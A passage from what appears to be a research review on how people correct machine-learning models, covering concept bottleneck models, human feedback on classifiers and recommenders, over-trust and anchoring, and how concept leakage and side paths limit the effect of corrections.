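It does measure over-trust. The model was right 70 per cent of the time, so a clinician who got every image right would agree with it that often. When clinicians changed nothing, they agreed with it 81.8 per cent of the time, so they must have accepted some wrong answers unless the model was more accurate than usual on those images. When they intervened, they agreed with its original answer 65.6 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), and Furby and colleagues concluded that people who did not intervene over-trusted the model, while intervening helped the others judge it better.

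The figures support a weaker conclusion. They compare judgements, although the paper describes them as a comparison between people, and the 88 judgements without a change include many by clinicians who intervened on other images. Clinicians presumably used the sliders when an answer looked wrong to them, which would lower agreement in those cases whatever the sliders did and leave the easier images among the judgements without a change. Twelve people each saw the model's ten answers, and 36 of these 120 suggestions were wrong. If 16 of the wrong suggestions fell among the 32 judgements with changes, the model would have been right in 77 per cent of the rest, and most of the apparent over-trust would disappear. The clinicians reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

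### Better concept scores, the same labels

The most important result of the two studies is that people's corrections improved the model's labels or suggestions only in some cases, all with the inaccurate blackjack adviser. In the skin study and with that adviser, the corrections generally made the concept scores more accurate or left them about as accurate as before. But the model's labels for the skin images were about as accurate as before after one to three changes and less accurate after more, although the oracle experiments would lead one to expect better labels. The accurate adviser's suggestions also got worse, while the inaccurate adviser's suggestions either improved or held steady.

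Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 29 of the blackjack players' 243 altered the model's label, so most changes could not have improved it. In the earlier example, correcting the speckled breast leaves the label the same because the correction, though accurate, is too small to outweigh the error about the wing. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts. A dermatologist corrects the concepts that matter to dermatologists, but the model may give them hardly any weight.

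A true correction can even make a right label wrong. Suppose the bird is a young blackbird with a speckled breast, and the model scores both the black wing (0.5) and the speckles (0.4) too low. With brown wing at 0.2, blackbird gets 1.0 and thrush 0.8, so the model correctly picks blackbird. Correcting only the speckles raises thrush to 1.4 and makes the label wrong, because the two errors had been offsetting each other. An oracle that corrects every concept will eventually fix the wing too, but people in these studies changed only two or three concepts per case.

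Many of the changes weren't meant as corrections. The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the person adjusted a concept once and moved it close to 0 or 1. By that definition, 160 of the 243 changes in the blackjack study and 45 of the clinicians' 93 were not corrections. Players reversed 60 of their changes. The accurate adviser's concept scores were 99.8 per cent correct, so nearly any change made them worse. People were apparently trying out the sliders to see what the model would do. That is a sensible way to learn about the model, but it makes the model's accuracy after the changes a poor measure of how well people can correct it.

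The inaccurate adviser is therefore the most informative case. Its mistakes involved aces and sevens, which anyone can read, and the right move depends heavily on the hand's total. It got 96.4 per cent of concepts right but suggested the right move for only 81.3 per cent of hands, so a few misread cards led to many wrong moves. Under these conditions, people could do some of what the oracle had done.

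The skin study had none of these advantages. Its interface showed the concepts in a scrolling list, and clinicians chose which ones to correct. Shin and colleagues had found that starting with the concepts most likely to change the prediction helped on skin images. An interface could mark those concepts, but it would then steer people towards what most affects the model's prediction, which a dermatologist might not consider important.

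### Directing a classifier's attention

People can also correct which parts of an image a model uses, instead of the concepts it reports. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. Their bird classifier divides a photograph into a grid of 49 squares, compares them with the same squares in similar training photographs, and shows which pairs match. In the interactive version, users could choose which squares the classifier compared and see a new prediction.

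The 18 participants were mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, whom the researchers chose because the interface was complex. They were experts in the technology and not necessarily in birds. In 1,400 decisions, they accepted or rejected the classifier's original answer, which was wrong half of the time. They judged correctly in 73.57 per cent of cases with the interactive version and 72.68 per cent with fixed explanations. (Furby and colleagues cite these two figures the wrong way round.)

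People found wrong answers hard to reject. They judged the classifier's answer correctly about 86 per cent of the time when it was right, but only about 60 per cent when it was wrong, with or without the interactive controls. The controls may sometimes have misled them. When the classifier repeated a wrong answer after they had redirected it, they judged correctly in only 52.6 per cent of cases, close to chance. When it switched to the correct answer, they judged correctly in 65.4 per cent. People seem to have taken a repeated answer as confirmation, although a classifier can easily repeat a mistake.

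Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. Most of the birds were large, clear and in the middle of the picture, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image. And in many cases it could not recognise the bird whichever part it used. Both conditions would also limit the benefit of correcting concepts, which helps only if the model has made a mistake that the user can fix.

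### An editable reading profile

The strongest result in favour of editing comes from a system that recommends scientific papers, described in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023). The system, which is related to the concept bottleneck model, summarises a person's reading as a list of concepts, such as "sentiment analysis". For each concept, it finds the sentences in the person's papers that fit best and averages them to represent what the concept means for that reader. It then looks for new papers close to these averages. A user can select "sentiment analysis" to get recommendations based only on that part of her reading, or exclude it to get recommendations based on everything else.

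The participants were 20 computer science researchers, most of whom had written between one and five papers. They were experts on their own topics, not lay people. Each started with 20 to 25 papers, some of them chosen by a program that was deliberately allowed to stray from the person's interests. They first edited the list of concepts, deleting about five and adding one, and saved any recommended papers they wanted to read. Then they adjusted the profile and looked at new recommendations, two or three times on average.

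They also spent 20 to 25 minutes with a comparison system that had no concepts, where they could only include or exclude whole papers from their starting set. This is closer to labelling examples. The ranking score in the table reaches 100 when all the papers a user saved are at the top of the list.

| Part of the list scored | Concepts, before | Concepts, after | Whole papers, before | Whole papers, after |
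|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 papers | 50.9 | 74.8 | 48.3 | 67.5 |
| First 20 papers | 71.7 | 86.2 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

Working with concepts improved the scores by 20 per cent for the longer list and 47 per cent for the shorter one. After the initial tidying, users mostly selected or excluded concepts, doing so 7.2 times on average and typing in only 0.68 new ones. This is simpler than editing concept values, which is how later accounts explain the improvement.

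Users of the comparison system improved their recommendations almost as much, by 18 to 40 per cent, and the difference in gains was not statistically significant. The study shows that researchers can steer their recommendations, but not that steering with concepts works better than steering with whole papers.

### Why the recommender did so much better

Part of the contrast comes from what each study compared. The 20 to 47 per cent is the difference between a user's first list and her last. The blackjack and bird studies compared people who had a tool with people who lacked it or didn't use it. The recommender's nearest equivalent is the comparison with whole papers, which also found no significant advantage. That comparison is stricter in one way, because the other system also gave users some control.

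The standard of success also differed. A researcher who says she wants fewer papers on sentiment analysis is right by definition, and she judges the new list herself, knowing what she asked for. A blackjack player can be sincere but wrong according to the strategy guide. The dermatologists faced the hardest standard, since whether a skin lesion is malignant doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

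The recommender was also built to respond to edits. In a simulation with 280 pairs of users and concepts, selecting a concept raised a measure of its presence in the top 20 papers from 36.7 to 49.8, and excluding it lowered the measure to 25.9. Each edit can improve a ranking a little, whereas correcting a classifier's concepts only helps once the label changes. Unwanted topics were deliberately included in the starting papers, so there was plenty to fix. This was also true of the inaccurate blackjack adviser, but not the accurate one.

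One exclusion in the recommender also changes a whole list of 30 papers and every list after it, even though the model's parameters stay the same. The effort is therefore worthwhile much sooner than in the blackjack game, where a player who corrected a misread seven had to do it again in the next hand.

Recent work on recommenders has focused on whether edits take effect. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) edits written profiles automatically and has two language models check that nothing else in the profile has changed. *CLEAR* (2026) tests an editable profile in a recommender already in public use. An interest that a user adds must pass several stages of selection and ranking before it affects what she sees, and randomised experiments showed that changes at more than one of these stages helped it get through.

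## The quality and cost of the feedback people give

Sliders, word lists and editable profiles restrict what a person can correct. The 13 students who wrote on printed emails at Oregon State University had no such limits, so their comments show what people without a computer science background want to tell a classifier. In 2009, Stumpf and colleagues sorted these comments by type and then gave some of them to a working program in two further experiments.

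### What people say when they can say anything

The messages came from one Enron employee's mailbox and belonged in four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each student worked for 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation. One was a rule, such as filing all mail from a certain sender under Resumé. Another was a list of up to five words that counted for the folder and up to five that counted against it. The third was the training message that had contributed most to the prediction, usually the most similar one. Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand, and none praised the words that counted against a folder.

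The researchers identified 331 suggestions and complaints, and classified them by the change they called for.

| Change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" |
| Adjust a word's weight | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Process the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine features | 5% | Treat a first and last name as a unit |
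| Use links between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the original message |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Require equal numbers of words for and against |

The explanations influenced the suggestions. The word lists prompted 69 per cent of the suggestions about weights, and the similar messages prompted 63 per cent of those about combinations. Some complaints were about the display rather than the model. One student objected that "points" was the only word given as a reason. The classifier had used all the words in the messages, but the display showed only the strongest words the messages shared. Acting on this complaint would have meant changing the model to fix a problem with its explanation.

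Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two algorithms that made the predictions could use slightly more than half of the suggestions. These were changes to words, weights or combinations that needed only knowledge of English (27 per cent) or common sense (24 per cent), such as knowing that "qualifications" suggests a job application. Many of the others depended on facts about Enron or required something the algorithms could not do, such as linking a reply to the original message.

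The students also made filing mistakes. They disagreed with the program on 28 per cent of the messages, and in about a fifth of these cases their choice differed from the mailbox owner's.

### The same suggestions used in two ways

Both follow-up experiments used the students' suggestions about words to improve a naive Bayes classifier that sorted mail into two of the folders, Personal and Enron News. The classifier learned from 50 messages and from each student's feedback on up to 11 more, and the researchers tested it on 371 others. For comparison, they also trained it on the students' folder choices alone.

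One experiment used the constraints mentioned earlier. The program deleted any word a student had rejected. Any word the student had promoted had to count in favour of the folder and predict the folder better than the ten best words the student had not chosen. When the suggestions came from the word lists, average accuracy fell from 64 to 59 per cent, and nine of the 13 students made the classifier worse. One student's advice lowered its accuracy from 65 to 29 per cent.

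The other experiment treated the student as a second classifier. For each folder, the program kept a list of the words the student considered important. It then scored every unsorted message for each folder:

score = (number of the student's words for that folder in the message) × (the classifier's confidence in that folder)

Suppose a message contains three of a student's words for Enron News and one for Personal, while the classifier is 40 per cent confident in Enron News and 60 per cent in Personal. The scores are 1.2 and 0.6, so the message goes into Enron News with a margin of 0.6. The program added the ten messages with the widest margins to its training data and retrained. Average accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent, and 11 of the 13 students improved the classifier. Suggestions prompted by similar messages raised accuracy only from 64 to 68 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance.

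The 77 per cent score is little better than the 76 per cent a program would have scored by putting every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged. The comparison between the two methods is more informative, because the same suggestions from the same 13 people led to results 18 points apart. A poor result therefore does not in itself mean that people gave poor feedback.

### Choosing edits by the latest score

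The students never saw how their suggestions affected the classifier. A running score could have shown them, but it can also mislead people. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 researchers and students with machine-learning training to improve a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases.

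Participants went through the 56 words that best separated the two kinds of review. For each word, they saw ten examples of its use and the classifier's F1 score with and without that word, measured on 100 other reviews. They then kept or deleted the word, and the program retrained the classifier after each deletion.

They deleted 28 words on average. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing. This small fall could be due to chance (p = 0.23), but the improvement clearly did not carry over to those reviews.

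The likely reason is that 100 reviews are too few to judge a single word. The two scores typically differed by 0.04 to 0.05, which means four or five reviews changed category. One feature among 6,460 will seldom have that large an effect on reviews in general. By following the scores, people partly fitted the classifier to the peculiarities of those 100 reviews, which is called overfitting.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different texts, algorithms and ways of choosing edits. Editing did not improve F1 on average, whether the simulated user followed the score, the meaning of the words or a mixture. One strategy was to edit until the model correctly classified the text it had got most badly wrong. The researchers expected this to do the most harm, because an edit that fixes one text can spoil others, but it did no worse than the other strategies. Editing helped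 slightly with 500 labelled texts and did harm with 5,000. EluciDebug's users also gained most from editing when they had few labels.

The result is consistent with the success of Ribeiro's crowd workers, whose deletions helped with web pages from outside the original collection. The film classifier had no flaw as obvious as a reliance on surnames, and its test reviews came from the same collection as its training reviews. Participants also chose from the words that best separated the two kinds of review, so there may have been few worth deleting.

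### When people are unsure

Unlike an oracle, a person may be unable to see a bird's tail because a branch hides it, or be unsure whether an x-ray shows a lesion. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied how such uncertainty affects corrections.

In the earlier example, the model mistook a shaded thrush for a blackbird, with totals of 1.8 for blackbird and 0.6 for thrush. Setting the black-wing score to 0 corrected the label. Someone who can't make out the colour might enter 0.5 instead, but blackbird's total then falls only to 1.0, and the label stays wrong.

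If people express doubt in words, someone has to decide what number each word stands for. If "probably not black" becomes 0.25, blackbird's total drops to 0.5 and the label changes to thrush. If it becomes 0.4, the total is 0.8 and the label doesn't change. The people who labelled the standard collection of bird photographs marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues point out that a single mark for wing colour doesn't show which other colours the person thought possible.

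They first simulated uncertainty by making the concept values used as corrections less definite. One model used 13 concepts to judge whether a chest x-ray was free of abnormalities, and another added handwritten digits. Even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained only on definite labels. Training with some uncertainty in the labels recovered part of the benefit, even when the amount differed from what the model was later given, but training with too much uncertainty did harm.

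These simulations involved no people and assigned the same level of uncertainty to every concept, whereas a real birdwatcher might be certain about the wing and have no idea about the tail.

### Reasons that make sense to people

People can also be certain about a concept and still misjudge its value to the model. In an example from Qu, Arguello and Wang, the word "problems" is a sign of a positive product review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Someone looking for misleading words might well delete it. Other suggestions are correct but redundant. The Oregon students proposed "enron" for the Enron News folder, but the classifier had already learned that word.

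Wu and colleagues measured how far people rely on a word's meaning when the score points the other way. They gave 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the task of keeping or deleting 56 words, but invented the scores. Strongly emotional words such as "amazing" came with a predicted loss as often as with a predicted gain. The workers' decisions fitted this formula:

log-odds of keeping a word = −1.301 + 1.061*S* + 3.464*P* − 0.621*SP*

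*S* is the predicted gain from keeping the word and *P* is the strength of its emotional meaning. A log-odds value *x* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). If *S* runs from −1 for the largest possible loss to 1 for the largest possible gain, and *P* is 1 for the strongest emotional meaning, a neutral word with the largest gain has a 44 per cent chance of being kept, while a strongly emotional word with the largest loss has an 85 per cent chance.

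The machine-learning practitioners' decisions followed nearly the same formula, with coefficients of 1.099 for the score and 3.270 for emotional meaning. The practitioners were more consistent with one another than the crowd workers, but rated the score less important to their decisions (1.96 out of 5, against 3.24). Training in machine learning therefore did not make people rely more on the evidence about the model. The study can't show which group would have produced the better classifier, because the crowd workers had no real model to edit.

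Practitioners can also misread explanations in other tasks. In Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, 18 machine-learning practitioners used several kinds of explanation to look for faults in an image classifier for bird species. A typical fault would be identifying a gila woodpecker by the cactus it sits on. Two thirds of the practitioners succeeded. Some identified the wrong fault because they took the explanations as confirmation of what they already suspected.

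Automated feedback has done about as well as human feedback in the few available comparisons, including the test of GPT-3.5-turbo with CBDebug. Wu and colleagues found that human intuition did no better or worse than a program that simply followed the score, but neither helped.

### The price of a judgement

Most papers report only how long a session lasted, so the time per judgement has to be estimated by dividing the session time by the number of judgements. These estimates allow only a rough comparison, partly because some include time spent waiting for the model to retrain, and because the students who commented freely were thinking aloud.

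| Task | Study and participants | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Label an email | Kulesza and colleagues, little or no programming experience | 10 seconds |
| Edit a word or label an email | Kulesza and colleagues, little or no programming experience | 17 seconds |
| Keep or delete a word, invented scores | Wu and colleagues, crowd workers | 15 seconds |
| Keep or delete a word, real scores | Wu and colleagues, practitioners | 19 seconds |
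| Mark misleading words in a message | Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers | 22 seconds |
| Choose concepts to remove from a list of ten | Yuksekgonul and colleagues, practitioners | 34 seconds |
| Comment freely on an email, with word lists | Stumpf and colleagues, students | 2.7 minutes |

A single judgement is quick, but the total time grows quickly with the number of concepts. At 15 seconds each, checking all 6,460 features of the film classifier would take about 27 hours. In the bird model, a black wing may be good evidence for one species and irrelevant to another, so 112 attributes and 200 species give 22,400 possible weights. Checking every weight once would take 93 hours, and collecting ten votes on each, as in FIND, would take 930 hours.

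In practice, a program has to select what people check, and its selection affects how hard the work is. Active learning is a common method in which the program selects the cases whose labels would improve it most, usually those where its predictions are least certain. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) found that people had more trouble labeling cases correctly as training went on, because the program kept selecting more uncertain ones. People also found it hard to know when to stop.

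People can find questions about features more agreeable than requests for labels. Ghai and colleagues cite studies by Cakmak and colleagues in which people were more receptive to a robot's questions about features and thought a robot that asked them was more intelligent. But a constant stream of questions made people less aware of what was going on around them.

### Workload and agreement with the model

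Ghai and colleagues compared three ways of asking people for a label: showing only the case, adding the model's prediction, and adding both the prediction and an explanation. Explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and encouraged feedback that went beyond labels. They also increased mental workload and shifted people's judgements towards the model's.

This last effect, known as anchoring, makes the feedback less useful, because a person who accepts the model's wrong answer as the label trains the model on its own mistake. People's responses to explanations also varied with their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations don't always make the work feel harder, though, as the workload ratings for EluciDebug showed.

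Explanations can make errors look more acceptable even when people know the right answer. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) asked 349 people recruited online to judge a program that reads handwritten digits. Some participants saw three training images as an explanation for each answer. If the program read a 6 as a 0, for example, the images might be zeros that looked like the 6.

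Participants rated how correct each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated wrong answers higher when an explanation came with them, at 1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second. Explanations made no difference to the ratings of right answers. People still rated the explained errors as clearly wrong, so the danger of explanations misleading them is limited when the task is as easy as reading a digit. People might be more easily persuaded when they are less sure of the answer, but the study didn't test this.

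The explanations did not improve trust in the program as a whole, which depended on how often it was wrong and was lower at error rates above about 4 per cent. People also rated individual errors as more correct when they saw more of them. The average rating was 1.23 at an error rate of 3 per cent and 1.93 at 30 per cent. But at 3 per cent the program got only one of the 30 images wrong, so the lower average may reflect that image more than the error rate. Participants only rated the answers and could not correct the program.

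### Whether debugging teaches people when to rely on a system

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice at finding an AI system's mistakes helps people judge when to accept its advice. The 234 participants, recruited online, had to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with ten highlighted words and gave a final answer. They judged two batches of ten reviews, and the system was right on eight of the ten in each batch.

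Between the batches, three groups practised debugging on eight reviews, only four of which the system had judged correctly. They corrected the highlights, said whether the system's answer was right, and then saw how their corrections compared with the researchers'. A fourth group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way.

After debugging, people's accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent, although they would have scored 80 per cent by accepting all of the system's answers. When the system disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 28 per cent of the time, down from 34 per cent before debugging. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but the overall changes in reliance were not. These participants trusted the system too little, unlike the dermatologists discussed earlier, who may have trusted their model too much.

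He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early on gave people a bad impression of it. The evidence for this is weak. The change between batches did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that did no debugging, so tiredness may have contributed, as sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. Across all groups, people's estimate of the system's accuracy also stayed at about 5.8 reviews out of ten.

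The corrections never changed the system, so participants could not see it improve. The study shows that practice in criticising explanations is not enough to teach people when to rely on a system, but it did not test how their trust would change if the system responded to their corrections.

### Designs that make better use of feedback

The best-supported design choice is to treat feedback as evidence rather than as a command. The Oregon students' suggestions helped when the program weighed them against its own confidence, but did harm when it applied them as strict constraints. Training a concept model on uncertain labels is a similar approach, though the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations. Wu and colleagues also recommend treating edits as noisy observations that the program can later revise.

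This conflicts with the design principle that a system should always honour feedback, which Teso and colleagues take from the work on explanatory debugging. Users may stop giving feedback if the system disregards it. Other principles are that changes should be easy to reverse and that users should see what each change does. EluciDebug had both features, but nobody tested it without them, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

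How much users benefit from seeing the effects of their feedback depends on what they are shown. Marking each message that has just changed folders can reveal an unwanted side effect. But a running score on 100 reviews encouraged Wu's participants to make changes that did not help with new reviews. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the final model on data not used during editing. Using more reviews would also make the running score less erratic.

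Designers also have to decide when to show the model's answer. According to Ghai and colleagues, a questionnaire study by Rosenthal and Dey found that people labelled more accurately when they saw the system's prediction and context such as keywords. But seeing the prediction can also anchor people's answers. Asking for the person's answer first, as He and colleagues did, at least records a judgement that the system hasn't yet influenced.

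Pooling votes, as FIND did, reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If nine people judge a word independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller if people tend to make the same mistakes, and voting does harm when most people are wrong. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right about a word like "problems", the majority will be right just 27 per cent of the time. Testing the model on new data is a better guide for such words than collecting more votes.

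## Why correct feedback can fail to change the model

Suppose a user rightly decides that a bird classifier should ignore the background, and removes every concept whose name refers to it. This works only if each concept's score measures what its name suggests and no other part of the model carries information about the background. Otherwise the classifier may keep using the background or stop recognising some birds, and more careful feedback would not prevent either problem.

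### Concepts with the wrong names

Training pushes a model to score "leg colour" correctly, whichever part of the picture it uses. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to see which parts of a picture affected the concept scores in bird models like those of Koh and colleagues. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. This may be because the concept labels describe species, so a model that recognises the species also gets the leg colour right. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency maps may not suit this kind of model.

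Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured the mismatch in post-hoc models trained on the same photographs. For each photograph, they found the concept that contributed most to the prediction and checked it against the human labels. Even when the model named the right species, the bird had that concept only 55.4 per cent of the time. For one American redstart, which has a black throat, the leading concept was "white throat". Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the measure does not allow for the fact that the absence of a white throat can also be evidence for a species.

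The locations were poor too. Aysel and colleagues marked the one-twelfth of each picture's area where the response to the leading concept was strongest. The centre of the relevant body part fell inside this region 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a region placed at random.

Automatic naming adds another source of error. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a method that finds recurring patterns in CLIP's embeddings and names each one from a list of words. Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated the work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and found that many of the patterns the model used did not match their names. Their improved matching method produced concepts that were significantly more interpretable in a user study, but slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

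A correct edit can do a lot of harm when a concept has the wrong name. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to sort artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. They tested each model with its learned final layer and again with the correct rule, which assigns anything red, striped and square to the class "red striped square".

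| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts scored correctly | Correct labels, learned final layer | Correct labels, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures like the test pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Very different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

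A person who trusted the concept names would write the correct rule. In the third model, that rule would cut accuracy from 100 to 21 per cent. The problem doesn't show up with the learned final layer, because that layer adapts to whatever the scores actually measure. The 85 per cent in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because each object has only a few of the concepts and a program can get most of them right by marking them absent.

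Random labelling errors did little damage because they largely cancel out in training, but systematic errors do not cancel out. If a labelling program reports a boat whenever it detects water, the model learns that "boat" means water.

High accuracy is no evidence that the concepts' names are right. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random directions in the embedding, and the classifiers were nearly as accurate as ones with the same number of real concepts. Enough meaningless scores can preserve all the information in an embedding. If one score is x + y = 5 and another is x − y = 1, a final layer can recover x = 3 and y = 2, although neither score has a sensible name.

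Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check that requires no concept labels for the task. They train a small classifier to tell the pictures used for learning concepts from the pictures in the task. If its error rate is *e*, the estimated difference between the two sets is

difference = 2 × (1 − 2*e*)

This figure is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. In their tests, it correlated with the actual rise in concept errors at above 0.9. The check cannot detect systematic labelling errors, because measuring those requires true labels.

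### Leakage

A concept score can match the concept it is named after and still carry extra information about the label, which is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts, where one score reveals something about another concept, from task leakage, where a score reveals more about the label than the true concept would. Both can occur because most models use graded scores instead of a plain yes or no.

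Suppose a model is given 100 bird photographs, 50 on land and 50 on water. Grass is visible in 25 of the land photographs and none of the water photographs. The model gives "grass" a score of 0.9 where there is grass, 0.3 on land without grass and 0.1 on water. If 0.5 or more counts as yes, the model is right about grass in every photograph. But the score also separates land from water, because it is above 0.2 for every land photograph and below 0.2 for every water photograph.

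Now suppose a user removes the concept "land", and the model decides between the two kinds of bird by calculating

landbird total = 10 × grass − 2

A positive total means "landbird". Pictures with grass get 7, other land pictures get 1 and water pictures get −1, so the classifier still sorts every bird by its background. With true yes-or-no values for grass, it could have identified the background in only 75 of the 100 pictures, by treating every picture without grass as a water picture.

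Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to produce a wrong label. Suppose a landbird on bare earth has a grass score of 0.3 and a total of 1, so the model labels it correctly. If a user sees that there is no grass and sets the score to 0, the total falls to −2 and the label changes to "waterbird", because the correction erased the information the model was using.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in knee x-ray models that used only one of the ten clinical concepts. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of the first concept gave a typical error of 0.62 of a grade. A model that had learned the concept and the grade together had an error of only 0.49, although its single score was supposed to represent the same concept. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 using the true value and 0.44 using the model that learned both together. A model with all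 ten concepts was only slightly better, at 0.42.

Joint training causes this because it minimises a combined error:

error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

In joint training, the number λ sets how much the concepts matter. A score can drift away from its concept if this improves the grade prediction enough. Training the two stages separately removes this incentive. With one concept, separately trained models did about as well as the true concept value allowed, and with all ten their error was slightly higher than under joint training (0.44 against 0.42). Separate training therefore loses little accuracy where concept labels exist and the concepts cover the task well.

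Leakage doesn't show up in the usual accuracy figures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar concept and label accuracy but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more direct test. The test predicts the label from the concepts least related to it, once using their true values and once using the model's scores. If the scores predict the label better, they contain information about it that the true values don't.

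Leakage also affects which concepts a model selects. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant concepts with scores partly derived from those of the original concepts. With about five concepts per class, these decoys made up 35 to 78 per cent of the concepts that ordinary linear models selected across eight image datasets. For the team's own non-linear model, which replaces each concept's fixed weight with a curve, the share was 0 to 24 per cent. Bénard and colleagues explain that a concept's real effect often jumps at some threshold. A straight line fits this jump badly, so a linear model compensates by selecting other correlated concepts.

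Other remedies limit how much information the scores can carry. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained with such a limit became steadily more accurate on the bird photographs as a program corrected more groups of concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests a related design. On a set of animal photographs where every model had retained little irrelevant information, corrections worked almost equally well for all the designs. These remedies therefore probably help most where leakage is severe. Both studies took their corrections from the true labels, not from people.

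### A path around the concepts

Preventing leakage can lower accuracy if the named concepts don't contain enough information to determine the label. Some designers therefore add a second path that carries unnamed information from the image to the prediction. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls these designs "concept sidechannel models".

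Editing the named concepts does not change the side path. Suppose "water" adds 1.0 to a picture's total for "waterbird", and the side path, which also responds to water, adds 0.8. If the total for "landbird" is 0.6, removing "water" lowers the waterbird total from 1.8 to 0.8, which is still above 0.6, so the label stays the same. Corrections to single cases have the same limit. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the side path keeps its original value when someone changes a concept score.

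The hybrid models from the 2022 editing study have such a path, and they gained less from editing than the models without one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the unnamed part changes predictions only when necessary. It mostly did so when the concept part had low confidence, and in one of two photograph collections every change fixed a mistake. This is good for accuracy but is little evidence that people can steer the model, because a side path that relied on a spurious correlation would also appear to fix mistakes on ordinary test pictures.

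Measures of leakage can miss a side path. In *Measuring What Matters*, one model had the lowest leakage scores, 0.0017 and 0.0000, because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. Someone choosing a model by these scores would have picked one in which correcting a concept might do nothing.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposes a better test, which gives the model the concept scores of another, randomly chosen picture while leaving the side path unchanged. If the concept scores and the side path carry separate information, accuracy should fall by about as much as the concepts contribute. A smaller fall suggests that the side path duplicates the concept information.

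Designers can also weaken the side path. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* switches it off at random during training, which encourages the model to use the concepts where it can. The path then mainly helps with classes that the concepts cannot identify, and users can turn it off completely if they accept lower accuracy on those classes.

Reducing the bypass increases the effect of a user's mistakes as well as their correct feedback. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) presents a redesigned model that, on the bird photographs, benefited from correct concept values almost as much as an ordinary bottleneck model did. An older design with more room for unnamed information benefited less. But the models that gained most from correct values also lost most from wrong ones, which is a drawback because people often misjudge concepts.

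### Models with little else to use

Leakage and side paths make a removal do too little. A removal can also do too much if the model uses hardly anything else.

Bénard and colleagues tested this on MetaShift, the photograph collection from the 2022 study. In one scenario, beds appeared with cats in the training pictures and with dogs in the test pictures. The linear model recognised 78 per cent of the test beds, but none after the researchers set the "cat" concept to zero. Its accuracy across all five classes fell only from 90.6 to 76.4 per cent, because it still recognised the other four. The non-linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 87 to 82 per cent.

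Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied fully on the shortcut. But the test pictures showed dogs, so a score that measured only cats should have contributed little. The score came from CLIP, which gives almost any picture some similarity to the word "cat", and presumably more if the picture contains a dog. Removing the concept may therefore have lowered the total for "bed" in every picture so much that another class always scored higher. If so, the model may still have contained some information about beds, and rescaling the remaining weights might have recovered part of it.

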